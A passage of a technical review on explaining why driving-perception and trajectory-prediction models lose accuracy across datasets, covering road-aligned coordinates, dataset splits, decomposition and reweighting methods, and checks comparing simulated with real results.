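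The choice of road users in training also matters. When QCNet was trained to forecast only the one selected road user in each Argoverse 2 scene, its final error rose by 1.80 m on Waymo, compared with 1.07 m when it was trained on all road users. When QCNet was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, the same choice made almost no difference to its robustness.

### The mix of road users

Pedestrians cover less ground than cars, so the mix of road users in a dataset can change the average displacement error. Scoring each class separately avoids this. Feng and colleagues tested AutoBot on pedestrians alone and found that a model trained on Argoverse 2 had 25% higher error on Waymo than one trained on Waymo. In the reverse direction, the error was 14% higher. For vehicles, the figures were 79% and 29%. Pedestrian forecasts seem to transfer better, though the comparison doesn't show whether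 lanes, speeds or something else makes vehicles harder.

In HetroD, the drone dataset that Chen and colleagues recorded at six sites in Taiwan, pedestrians and people on two-wheelers make up 70% of road users, compared with 11.5% in Waymo. MTR's error on HetroD is 6.71 when trained on Waymo, 3.30 when trained on the drone dataset SinD, and 0.44 when trained on HetroD itself. Switching from Waymo to SinD changes both the viewpoint and the mix of road users, because 62% of those in SinD are also pedestrians or on two-wheelers. Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of drone data to its complete, unobstructed view, but this comparison does not separate the effect of the view from that of the mix.

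MTR starts its forecasts from a set of typical end points taken from its training data. Replacing these with end points from the test dataset left most of the gap, so the choice of end points is not the main cause.

### Straightening the road

Road-aligned (Frenet) coordinates describe a car's position by its distance along a lane's centreline and its offset to the side. On a bend with a 50 m radius, a car that follows its lane for 30 m is then 8.7 m to the side of its original heading. In road-aligned coordinates it has moved 30 m along and 0 m across, just as on a straight road. If a model's drop in accuracy on new roads disappears in these coordinates, road shape probably caused the drop.

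Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, ran this test on the first Argoverse dataset. They sorted 245,414 samples into ten groups by features such as lane angle, trained five models on seven groups and tested them on the other three. The table shows minFDE in metres after three seconds.

| Model | Familiar shapes | New shapes | Familiar, road-aligned | New, road-aligned |
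|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 1.39 | 3.75 | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| LSTM with map | 4.42 | 4.73 | 4.43 | 4.45 |
| WIMP | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| LaneGCN | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| HiVT | 1.21 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

Road-aligned coordinates remove between 70% and 92% of each model's inference gap. All five models do slightly worse on familiar road shapes, so the coordinates don't improve prediction everywhere. This is good evidence that road geometry causes most of the gap in this test, but Ye and colleagues divided the data by road shape, so geometry's share of the gap between two cities could be much smaller. Training AutoBot on Boston and testing it in Singapore, with and without road-aligned coordinates, would help measure that share.

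Even then, the coordinates would not remove the road's effect on behaviour. A driver who brakes for a bend still brakes in the converted data, but the road there looks straight.

### Putting a new road under an old track

Another approach edits the map ahead of a car but leaves its recorded history unchanged. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) found that several models then predicted paths that left the road, especially in sharp turns. Ye and colleagues report that such edits could make models fail in 60% of scenes. One model relied mainly on past motion, and further training on edited scenes made it use the road more.

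Later work reduced these failures. *Stay on Track* (2023) converts a model's inputs and outputs to road-aligned coordinates, which cuts off-road predictions by more than 90%. *Path Diffuser* (2025) starts from candidate paths that follow the lanes. In similar tests, this kept its forecasts on the edited roads, while other models' forecasts often went straight ahead. However, the candidates hold a constant speed, so following the road doesn't guarantee a realistic speed.

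These results show that some models neglect the map, but they don't measure how much of the performance loss between two cities is due to the road. Drivers slow down before they reach a bend. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s on a straight road and the tester adds a bend with a 20 m radius just ahead. Taking the bend at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. A comfortable limit of 3 m/s² allows only 7.7 m/s, and a driver braking gently at 2 m/s² would have started 41 m before the bend. The recorded history shows no braking, so the test combines a road and a driving style that don't occur together. An off-road forecast could come from neglecting the map or from relying on a history that shows no sign of a turn.

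Moving all the tracks from one city onto another city's map would be worse, because cars would cross kerbs and ignore junctions. An edited road also has no recorded future trajectories, so the tester can count off-road forecasts but can't calculate a displacement error to compare with the original loss.

Gentler edits reduce the first problem. At 15 m/s, a car can take a bend with a radius of at least 75 m without braking and stay within the comfortable limit. A tester could also adapt parts of the model separately. *Motion Style Transfer* (2022) updates only the part that processes the scene when the surroundings change, and only the part that processes past motion when behaviour changes. If adapting the scene part alone to local data recovered most of the lost performance, that would suggest the road was the cause, though this part might also learn to compensate for local driving habits.

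### Splitting one dataset by road, hour or weather

Selecting real scenes avoids impossible combinations. Chen and colleagues split HetroD in three ways and report these errors in brier-minFDE:

| Test scenes | MTR | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same sites, random split | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| New sites | 1.17 | 1.53 |
| Same sites, late morning instead of rush hour | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Prediction error more than doubles at new sites but barely changes at a different hour. Changing the hour comes close to changing only behaviour, because the road stays the same, but the test covers just a shift from busy to quieter traffic among the same local drivers. A new site changes driving habits and traffic as well as layout, and the model can no longer benefit from having memorised the place. The results therefore show that place matters more than time of day here, but they don't establish that layout matters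 more than behaviour.

The effects of weather are similarly hard to separate from those of location. *Shifts* (2021) divides motion data from a self-driving fleet by location and precipitation. The data has 388,406 training and 36,804 test sequences from six places in Russia, Israel and the United States, according to *Forecasting the Past* (2026). The standard "shifted" set includes scenes that differ from the training data in place, precipitation or both, so its overall score can't separate the two effects. Scoring dry and wet scenes separately in familiar and new places would give the four scores needed to calculate how location and precipitation interact. Even then, the measured effect of rain may combine changes in how people drive with changes in how accurately the fleet's sensors track them.

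*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of causes within one dataset. It splits about 45,000 Waymo scenes in three ways, each time holding out about 15% for testing. The first split holds out the scenes with the most background road users (those that don't affect the test vehicle's decisions) and deletes these road users from the test input. The second holds out the scenes most relevant to safety, and the third holds out those with unusual road networks. The table gives the percentage rise in minFDE from familiar to held-out scenes.

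| Model | Background road users | Safety relevance | Road network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without map or other road users | 12 | 3 | −5 |
| AutoBot | 27 | 21 | 37 |
| SceneTransformer | 23 | 8 | 17 |
| Wayformer | 21 | 11 | 8 |
| MTR | 21 | 11 | 8 |

Changing the road network hurts AutoBot most, while changing the background road users hurts the other three models most. But the baseline never receives data on other road users, so deleting them can't explain the 12% rise in its error. The crowded scenes must also contain motion that is harder to forecast. The unusual roads are mostly straight and seem easier, since the baseline improves there. Subtracting the baseline's change from each model's change makes the road network the worst factor for all four models, at 12 to 41 percentage points. This correction is rough because the baseline's errors are several times larger than those of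 the four models.

Which split looks most harmful also depends on the score. Averaged over all five models, the safety split raises minFDE the least but is the only one that raises the rate of predicted collisions, by 26%.

The evidence doesn't support a general ranking of the causes. Road layout has a measurable effect in several tests, but the held-out Waymo roads also have faster traffic, and no study has varied layout and driving habits independently. The ranking also depends on how extreme each split is. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split, and they tested transfer only from complex road networks to simple ones. Reversing that test and matching the scenes by speed would show whether the road network still has the largest effect.

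## Estimating shares from logs without an experiment

Operators often have only logs of frames from both domains, with the model's errors and some conditions, such as rain or time of day, recorded for each frame. Statistical methods can still explain part of the drop in performance by comparing how often each condition occurs in the two domains and how well the model performs when it does. These methods fail for conditions that occur only in the target domain, as a new sensor usually does.

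### Regressing errors on recorded conditions

The simplest analysis looks for conditions that predict errors. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, did this for pedestrians in the nuScenes validation data. They ran three camera-based and three lidar-based detectors and counted a pedestrian as found if the predicted centre lay within 2 m of the true one. They related errors to three groups of variables:

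- the pedestrian's distance, speed, heading, box size, apparent size (as an angle), occlusion, posture and category, such as adult or child
- the district, month, time of day and nuScenes rain label
- readings from the nearest weather station, including temperature, humidity, precipitation, wind, cloud cover and visibility

The study first compared each variable separately with the errors, using Kendall's tau and mutual information. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, detects errors that rise or fall steadily with a variable, while mutual information detects any kind of dependence but not its direction. The study then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict each error from all the variables together, and used Shapley values to rank the variables by their influence on the forest's predictions. The table shows which variables most influenced its predictions of missed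 pedestrians.

| Detectors | Most influential variables |
|---|---|
| FCOS3D, MonoDIS, SpatialDETR (camera) | distance, apparent size, occlusion |
| Megvii, TransFusion-L (lidar) | occlusion, speed, posture, apparent size |
| PointPillars (lidar) | box length, distance, district |

Camera detectors tend to miss distant pedestrians, and lidar detectors tend to miss people who are standing, sitting or lying down. The ranking of factors for PointPillars depends on the method, because speed and posture ranked high in the one-at-a-time analysis but low in the forest model.

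Weather showed little influence on any detector, but the data were unlikely to reveal a larger one. Precipitation never exceeded 3.4 mm per hour, visibility never fell below 6.3 km, and the temperature never fell below 21.7 °C. The station readings also miss local differences and stay constant within each 20-second scene, so the roughly 6,000 samples contain at most 150 independent weather observations.

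With so few scenes, weather readings can also identify the scene. The forest gave wind direction a moderate influence on PointPillars' misses, although wind has no obvious effect on a lidar. Kuznietsov and colleagues measured wind direction relative to the car, so it partly depends on which way the street runs. They warn that their rankings may not be causal, because forests that predict equally well can rely on different variables.

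### From a regression to shares of the gap

A condition's share of the performance lost between two domains depends on both its effect on errors and how much more common it is in the new domain. Even a correct ranking of conditions by their effect therefore doesn't give their shares. Distance, for example, can be the main cause of a camera detector's errors and still explain none of its loss in a new city, if pedestrians there are just as far away.

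Economists combine the two in the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, published in 1973 and used to explain pay gaps between groups. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, describe it as a forerunner of their own method. The analyst fits a linear model of the error in each domain, with intercept a and a coefficient b for each condition. If m is the average of a condition and s and t stand for source and target, the rise in error is the sum of two lines:

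- changed conditions = Σ b(s) × [m(t) − m(s)]
- changed effects = a(t) − a(s) + Σ m(t) × [b(t) − b(s)]

Suppose a detector misses 10% of visible pedestrians and 50% of occluded ones in the source domain, where 20% of pedestrians are occluded. Its overall miss rate is 18%. In the target domain, it misses 14% of visible pedestrians and 64% of occluded ones, and half are occluded, so its overall miss rate is 39%. The source miss rates for occluded and visible pedestrians differ by 40 points, so more frequent occlusion explains 40 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 12 points of the 21-point increase. The other 9 points come from the higher miss rates within each group.

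The division depends on order, like the single-change and last-change effects. With the target's coefficient of 50, occlusion would explain 15 points instead of 12. If the analyst also splits the second line among conditions, the result depends on how each condition is recorded. Occlusion contributes 0.5 × (50 − 40) = 5 points to that line, but if the analyst records visibility instead, the same data give −5 points, and the intercept absorbs the difference.

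### Reweighting source frames

Reweighting can also estimate a factor's share, without a linear model. In the example, occluded pedestrians make up 50% of the target and 20% of the source, so each occluded source pedestrian gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each visible one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted miss rate in the source is 30%, which is 12 points above the original rate, the same increase as before.

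Zhang and colleagues, whose *Why did the Model Fail?* also uses Shapley values to divide a loss, extend this to several changes at once:

1. Draw a causal graph of the recorded variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable's distribution, given its direct causes, is one candidate factor.
2. For each factor, train two classifiers to tell source frames from target frames. One sees the variable and its direct causes, and the other sees only the causes. Dividing the first classifier's odds that a frame is from the target by the second's gives the frame's weight.
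3. To estimate the score v(S) for a set S of changed factors, multiply each source frame's weights for the factors in S and take the weighted average of its errors.
4. Repeat step 3 for every set and compute the Shapley values.

Suppose the graph has an arrow from time of day to the number of pedestrians. For a particular frame, a classifier given only the time estimates the odds that the frame came from the target at 1.5 to 1, and one also given the number of pedestrians estimates them at 3 to 1. The frame's weight for the pedestrian factor is 3/1.5 = 2. If the target differed only in having more evening drives, it might also contain more pedestrians, but the two classifiers would give the same odds, and the method would attribute the whole loss to time of day.

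The analyst has to supply the causal graph because logs alone generally can't show which of two linked variables causes the other. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, only one factor had changed, but reversing an arrow in the graph split the loss between two factors.

Their main example with real records is medical. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the Midwestern United States and tested it on 250 patients in the South. To create a known difference, they made older patients rarer in the training data. The model's Brier score, the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366 in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. After they added more older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, the gap shrank by 36.6%. This supports choosing age as a target for repair, but it doesn't confirm the 29.5% share, because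 retraining changed the model and the true share is unknown.

Estimated shares can be useless when the sample is small. In a simulation where one factor's true share was 0.169, the method's mean squared error with 1,000 samples was 0.031, so the typical error was 0.18, larger than the share itself. With 50,000 samples, the typical error was about 0.045. Those samples were independent, unlike frames from the same drive, so a driving log would need many more frames to reach the same accuracy.

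### Without the full causal graph

Few analysts could draw a reliable causal graph for a city street. Feng and colleagues only require analysts to sort the variables roughly into baseline variables and those that may depend on them. For a pedestrian detector, place, weather and time of day could be baseline variables, and distance and occlusion could depend on them.

The method first changes the baseline variables to their target distribution, then the dependent variables, and finally the relationship between all of these and the outcome. The three resulting losses add up to the gap. Because the order is fixed, the baseline part is a single-change effect and the outcome part is a last-change effect.

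A second level ranks individual variables within the last two parts. Feng and colleagues divide the cases into groups with similar conditions and measure how well changing one variable alone would reproduce the pattern of gains and losses across those groups. A variable's share is therefore a share of explained variation, like R² in a regression, not a share of the points lost. The method doesn't break down the baseline part, so an analyst who wants to separate weather from place can't assign both to that part.

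In one test, a model that predicts hospital readmissions fell from 70% accuracy on general patients to 53% on heart-failure patients, mostly because the patients had different diagnoses. In another, a model that predicts public health insurance fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mostly because the relationship between people's characteristics and coverage differed between the states. Annual income contributed most to that difference. The method's confidence intervals did not show which of the two leading diagnoses mattered more, even with 3,750 records from each group of patients.

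### When the source has no matching frames

Each weight is a condition's share of the target frames divided by its share of the source frames. This works only if the source contains some frames with every condition found in the target, which statisticians call the overlap requirement. For example, if all target frames come from a new camera rig that recorded none of the source frames, the weight for that rig is undefined because its share of the source is zero.

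| Source frames from the new rig | Weight of each | Frames used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0 | undefined | 0 |

Source frames from the old rig get a weight of zero because the target has no frames from that rig. In the last row, all 1,000 source frames come from the old rig, so no weighting can make them represent the new one. In the middle row, the estimate can be computed, but with 10 independent frames and a miss rate of 30%, its standard error is 14 percentage points.

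Leaving the rig out of the list of conditions makes the calculation possible, but the rig's effect then becomes part of the unexplained remainder, along with the effects of labelling rules and anything else nobody recorded. KITTI and nuScenes have no overlap in lidar, cities or labelling rules. Analysing their logs could therefore estimate how much of the 60.6-point loss comes from, say, more distant or more heavily occluded cars, but could not divide the rest among individual factors.

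Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with partial overlap by comparing the domains only where they resemble each other. A classifier estimates which domain each case came from, and the method gives most weight to cases that could have come from either. The loss then has three parts:

- the source model's extra errors on these shared cases, compared with the source average
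- the difference between the domains on the shared cases
- the extra errors on target cases that are rare or absent in the source

A model that predicts employment was trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on the general population. The third part of the accuracy drop was the largest, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented the young, the first part was larger than before, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. With an entirely new rig, however, the training and test data share no cases.

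*ShapShift* (2026) reviews other methods that use optimal transport, which matches two distributions by moving points from one to the other. Moving a camera frame to a new rig would mean re-rendering it.

### A driving fleet that checks for overlap

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied reweighting to road tests by the Chinese company DiDi in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. They kept the driving software fixed and compared recordings in which another vehicle cut in front of the test car. They used a neural network to summarise each 10- to 15-second recording as 64 numbers, and a classifier to predict from those numbers which of two sets the recording came from.

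Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier distinguished recordings from two weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and recordings from two regions in the same week with 66.5%. Lu and colleagues treat about 60% as the limit for their method, so they did not try to correct the regional difference. For the weekly data, they found groups of similar recordings that had become more or less common and reweighted only those. Some of the changes had clear causes, such as more U-turns, more cut-ins by large vehicles and temporary changes to the road.

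After reweighting, the first week's data predicted the rate of uncomfortable driving in two later weeks to within 0.96% and 0.50%. Reweighting is useful for comparing test results, but it gives weaker evidence about causes. Lu and colleagues calculate discomfort from the movements of the test car and the vehicles around it, and the 64 numbers summarise those same movements, so the weights may match the discomfort itself as well as the traffic that caused it.

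The regional result matters more for attribution. Two regions differed too much for the method to work, even with the same software and with recordings reduced to movements and road features. Camera images from two different rigs would be even easier to tell apart.

### Images as inputs

A classifier given whole images can recognise a domain from resolution or colour alone. Lidar can also reveal the domain, as Wang and colleagues showed with a classifier that almost perfectly identified a car's dataset from its lidar points. The more certain such a classifier is, the closer most frames' weights come to zero, so a few frames dominate the estimate.

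One response is to replace each image with a short list of features from a neural network. Zhang and colleagues did this for tissue images from five hospitals and attributed most of the performance loss to changes in the images rather than changes in how pathologists labelled them. For a driving model, this division would combine the effects of camera, weather and place into a single share for images.

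The choice of features can also change the estimated shares. Cai and colleagues compared two satellite-image classifiers that both did worse on images from later years and a different mix of regions. Most of the ordinary classifier's drop in performance came from changes in its features. The other classifier had been trained to make features from the two domains look alike, and most of its drop came from a changed relationship between features and labels. That training had reduced the visible difference between the domains without improving performance on the target domain.

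*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) is the closest medical parallel to separating the effect of a new sensor from that of new labelling rules. It applies the method of Zhang and colleagues to a model that outlines lesions, using brain scans from 53 patients with multiple sclerosis. The table shows the loss it attributes to each cause, in percent of the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap.

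| What they changed | Attributed to images | Attributed to labels |
|---|---|---|
| The person labelling | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 8.9 |
| The imaging centre | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 2.6 ± 5.8 |

In each row, the intended cause has the larger average, but the spreads exceed all four averages. The training data also included no scans from the test centre, so overlap is doubtful. Gordaliza and colleagues constrained their classifiers to prevent overfitting, which can make the weights less extreme but can't supply scans like those from the test centre. They recommend testing the method on synthetic data with known causes.

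### Unrecorded and correlated conditions

When a log omits a cause of failure, the conditions it does record can seem to have changed their effect. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model in West Virginia without data on education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The decomposition attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between personal characteristics and employment. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Similarly, if a driving log doesn't record dirt on the lens, the same streets might seem to have become harder.

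Recording more conditions doesn't always help, because some are consequences of others. Rain, for example, reduces the number of lidar points on each vehicle. A regression that includes both rain and point count may attribute most of the loss to the point count and make rain look harmless. A regression meant to estimate the overall effect of rain should therefore exclude the point count.

Correlated conditions are harder to handle when neither causes the other. If a fleet's source data contains only dry days and wet nights, a regression can't separate the effect of rain from that of darkness. Reweighting also fails, because the source has no dry nights to represent a change in light alone.

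Several checks can expose an unreliable estimate:

1. Calculate the effective number of frames, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a frame's weight. In the occlusion example, 1,000 source pedestrians count as 640. If thousands of frames count as a few dozen, the overlap is too poor.
2. Compare the reweighted source with the target on every condition that the weights should have matched.
3. Split the source drives at random into two halves and run the whole analysis on them. All the shares should be close to zero.
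4. Remove most of the night drives from one half and run it again. The method should now attribute any difference in score mainly to night.

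## Checking whether different attributions agree

Two attributions contradict each other only if they divide the same loss. If one team finds that the lidar causes most of a detector's loss between Waymo and nuScenes, and another finds that car size causes most of it between KITTI and Waymo, both can be right. Before comparing shares, a tester should confirm four things:

- Both attributions cover the same source and target domains, in the same direction.
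- Both divide the same gap, either the inference gap or the training gap.
- Both use the same score, with the same matching rule and threshold.
- Both concern the same model, with the same architecture and training data.

A share must also have the same definition in both, whether that is a single-change effect, a last-change effect or a Shapley value.

Once these conditions hold, the tester can relax one of them at a time to find out how widely the attribution applies.

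### Five checks

1. The parts add up. Pass: the effects and interactions sum to the measured loss between source and target, within the margin of error.
2. The ranking survives swapping source and target. Pass: for a second model, trained in the old target domain, no two factors change places unless their effects differ by less than the margin of error.
3. The ranking survives a change of architecture. Pass: the same rule holds for at least one model of a different type, trained on the same data.
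4. The result survives another way of changing the same factor. Pass: both methods give the same effect, within their combined margins.
5. The ranking survives a move from simulation to real data. Pass: the factors that clearly lower the score in simulation also lower it on real roads, in the same order, and no large real factor is missing.

Shapley values always sum to v(∅) − v(N), so passing the first check may show only that the arithmetic is right. A more informative check compares v(N), the score after every listed factor has changed, with the score in the actual target domain. Suppose a detector scores 70 in its source domain, 40 in a simulation with the target's lidar, weather and cars, and 25 in the real target city. The listed factors account for 30 of the 45 points lost. The other 15 come from the simulator or from factors missing from the list.

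The swap needs a second model because reversing the test with the first one adds no information. Returning one factor to its source value simply gives the last-change effect with the opposite sign. The two inference gaps may also have opposite signs, since a move to a harder domain becomes a move to an easier one. Averaging them removes this problem:

average gap = [A(s, s) + A(t, t) − A(s, t) − A(t, s)] / 2

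The two training gaps have the same average as the two inference gaps because both pairs use the same four scores. Between KITTI and nuScenes, PointRCNN's inference gaps are 60.6 and 10.5 points and its training gaps are 12.9 and 58.2 points, so both pairs average 35.6 points.

Two rankings can also match by chance. Two random orderings of three factors agree completely one time in six, while two random orderings of five factors do so one time in 120. A tester who compares only scene, weather and time of day therefore learns little from a perfect match.

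For the fifth check, a simulator doesn't have to reproduce every loss exactly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which is about robots that follow language instructions, puts more weight on whether a simulator preserves the ranking of control policies and their pattern of failures under each kind of change. This standard is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but predicting how many points a repair will recover also requires the simulated losses to match the real ones in size.

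### Pedestrian detectors on synthetic and real images

*Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) compares how many factors affect detection in synthetic and real images. It covers six networks. Faster R-CNN, FCOS, RetinaNet and SSD300 draw boxes around pedestrians, Mask R-CNN also outlines them, and Keypoint R-CNN also marks points on their bodies. The researchers trained all six on KI-Absicherung, a computer-generated dataset of more than 200,000 urban traffic images, and then trained all but Keypoint R-CNN further on CityPersons, a set of 3,500 real street images.

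Some of the 21 factors examined, such as brightness, contrast and edge strength, come from pixel values. Others describe the pedestrian's box, such as its height and how much it overlaps with other people's boxes (crowdedness). The rest come from annotations, including distance, occlusion, fog and wet roads.

To score a factor, they followed these steps:

1. Leave out pedestrians more than 50 m away.
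2. Calculate how recall, the share of pedestrians found, changes with the factor. For factors that describe a whole image, such as fog, also use the F1 score, which combines recall and precision.
3. Calculate the correlation between the factor and the score, averaged over the networks.
4. Plot the score against the factor, next to a histogram of how often each value occurs in the training data.
5. Accept the factor only if the score changes with it in a way that the histogram does not explain.

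The last step guards against blaming a factor for failures caused by a shortage of training examples. The team made this judgment by eye, partly because a correlation can miss a curved relationship. For example, they accepted edge strength along a pedestrian's outline as a factor despite its low correlation.

The nine accepted factors were occlusion, distance, box height, crowdedness, fog, wet roads, and the strength of edges in the whole image, in the background and along the pedestrian's outline. Occlusion had the largest effect. The correlations for occlusion, contrast and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels in the box are) were similar on synthetic and real images. Those for foreground brightness, overall edge strength and contrast with the background differed more.

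In *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, a thesis on the same experiments, Smajić (2022) rated the severity of each factor. The table shows the 14 factors measured on both kinds of image.

| Factor | Synthetic images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, entropy, outline edges, box aspect ratio | High | High |
| Distance, background edges | Medium | Medium |
| Overall edge strength | Low | Low |
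| Brightness, contrast, contrast with background | None | None |
| Box height | Medium | High |
| Number of visible pixels | None | High |
| Crowdedness | Medium | None |
| Foreground brightness | Low | None |

Ten of the 14 ratings match, whereas about four would match by chance. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.68 (both figures calculated here).

But the ratings depend heavily on judgement. Smajić accepted 16 factors, while the conference paper accepted nine. The seven extra factors include entropy and box aspect ratio, two of the four rated high on both datasets. A factor can also have the same rating on both datasets but affect detection differently. Distance is rated "medium" on both, yet the detectors did worse on the nearest synthetic pedestrians than on those somewhat farther away, while on real images they did best on the nearest ones. Occlusion had little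 effect on synthetic images until it reached about 40%, but on real images recall fell steadily from the start.

Some of the mismatches may come from the small real test set, which has 500 images compared with 145,518 synthetic ones. Recall fell by over 30% for the brightest synthetic pedestrians but hardly changed for bright real ones. Very crowded pedestrians appeared only in the synthetic data, so the full effect of crowding could not be measured on the real images.

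The agreement may also partly result from the study's design. The networks tested on real images had started from the synthetic-image networks and could have kept some of their weaknesses. CityPersons has no occlusion percentages, so Smajić estimated them with a regression model fitted to synthetic pedestrians. The model's average error on other synthetic pedestrians was 9.6 percentage points.

The comparison also leaves out the conditions that matter most when a car moves to another climate, because only the synthetic dataset records them. In that dataset, dense fog lowered the score by over 50%, and wet roads and a low sun each lowered it by about 10%. Each network was also tested in the domain where it was last trained, so the ratings show what makes pedestrians hard to detect in each dataset, not what share of an inference gap each factor causes.

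### Later tests against real conditions

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) covers the weather and lighting conditions that CityPersons lacks. It tests segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, the source of CityPersons' street images, on two sets of difficult images. One set is Cityscapes images with 15 artificial changes, such as noise, blur and painted-on snow, at the middle of five strengths. The other is ACDC, a dataset of real streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how closely the networks' scores on the two sets were correlated.

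| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC overall | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy on average, though not for every condition. That conclusion is reasonable for choosing between networks but not for attribution, because the correlations only show whether networks that handle artificial snow well also handle real snow well. They don't show whether the two kinds of snow cause equal losses, or whether snow is worse than fog. Artificial snow could lower every network's score by twice as many points as real snow, and the correlation could still be 1.

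Artificial frost predicts performance in real fog better than artificial fog does, which adds to this doubt. One explanation is that some networks are more robust than others, whatever the change. The two weakest correlations, for fog and night, could also be zero. With the 26 combinations of architecture and image network listed for Cityscapes, the 95% range is roughly −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and −0.13 to 0.60 for night.

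Closed-loop tests can also miss real failures. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) repeated disturbances from simulation on a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot. When a disturbance made the simulated robot fail, the real one also failed in 95% of cases. But the simulation predicted only 67% of the real failures, missing 28. These figures imply about 57 correctly predicted failures and three false alarms. Disturbances that made the simulated robot fail sooner also tended to make the real one fail sooner, with a correlation of 0.62. The simulation fails the fifth check because it misses too many real failures, although it passes the part on false alarms.

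When an attribution fails the fifth check, intermediate tests can help locate the reason. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure software simulation, a real vehicle in a simulated environment, mixed reality and real-world driving. When failures in one setting did not carry over to another, it traced the discrepancy to differences in vehicle control, perception or behaviour. Mixed reality made perception more realistic without compromising safety or control. If night seemed to harm performance in software simulation but not in mixed reality, the simulated images would be the first thing to examine.

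Such tests are still uncommon. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or reduce differences between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 measured more than one of sensor realism, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even measuring several doesn't establish which difference changed a test's outcome. For example, a small timing error in the simulator may determine whether the car crashes, even if inaccurately drawn rain has no effect on its braking.

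### The checks applied

The table applies the five checks to the main studies. "Real" means a study already used real data, and a dash means there is no suitable result to judge by.

| Study and factors | Adds up | Swap | Other architecture | Other method | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues: town, weather | Pass | – | Pass | – | – |
| Mallak and Maalouf: scene, time | Pass | – | Fail | – | – |
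| Sun and colleagues: weather, time | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Bader and colleagues: camera geometry | Partly | – | Fail | – | – |
| Embacher and colleagues: camera position | – | – | Partly | Partly | – |
| Richter and colleagues: lidar | Pass | Pass | – | Pass | Real |
| Xu and colleagues: rain, place | Partly | – | – | – | Real |
| Wang and colleagues: car size | Partly | Pass | Partly | Fail | Real |
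| Zheng and colleagues: camera corrections | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | Real |
| Navarro and colleagues: traffic, roads | – | – | Partly | – | Real |
| Bayzidi and colleagues: pedestrian and image factors | – | – | Pass | – | Partly |

Some grades combine results from several teams. The second method for lidar is thinning ZOD scans, and the car-size swap uses the Waymo-to-KITTI tests by Eskandar and colleagues.

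No study passes all five checks. The simulator studies by Dosovitskiy and colleagues and by Mallak and Maalouf measured every combination of two factors, but nobody has repeated those combinations on real roads. Most of the studies on real data leave combinations untested or part of the loss unexplained. Large interactions, such as the one between scene and time, therefore remain untested outside simulation.

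### A partial agreement about lidar

The quality of the lidar used in testing matters whichever lidar the detector trained on. Richter and colleagues found this for both of their detectors, and Eskandar and colleagues for all nine of theirs.

The agreement is more convincing because these results come from different cars, detectors and ways of changing the lidar. It is still only partial, because the detector trained on the sparse Rooftop data benefited from more beams only at the loose threshold. More beams may therefore help detectors find objects more reliably than they help them draw accurate boxes.

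### Why the other results disagree

The disagreement over car size comes mainly from the datasets, and to a lesser extent from the remedy. Eskandar and colleagues tried two remedies, a new default box and random resizing of training cars, on a SECOND detector trained on Waymo. The two can be compared fairly because the detector design and the pairs of datasets are the same. Switching the target from KITTI to nuScenes reduces the gain in AP by 48 points with the new default box and by 30 with random resizing. Switching from the new default box to resizing reduces the gain by only 25 points on KITTI and 7 on nuScenes. A claim that car size is the main cause of failure therefore needs to specify the datasets and, less importantly, the remedy.

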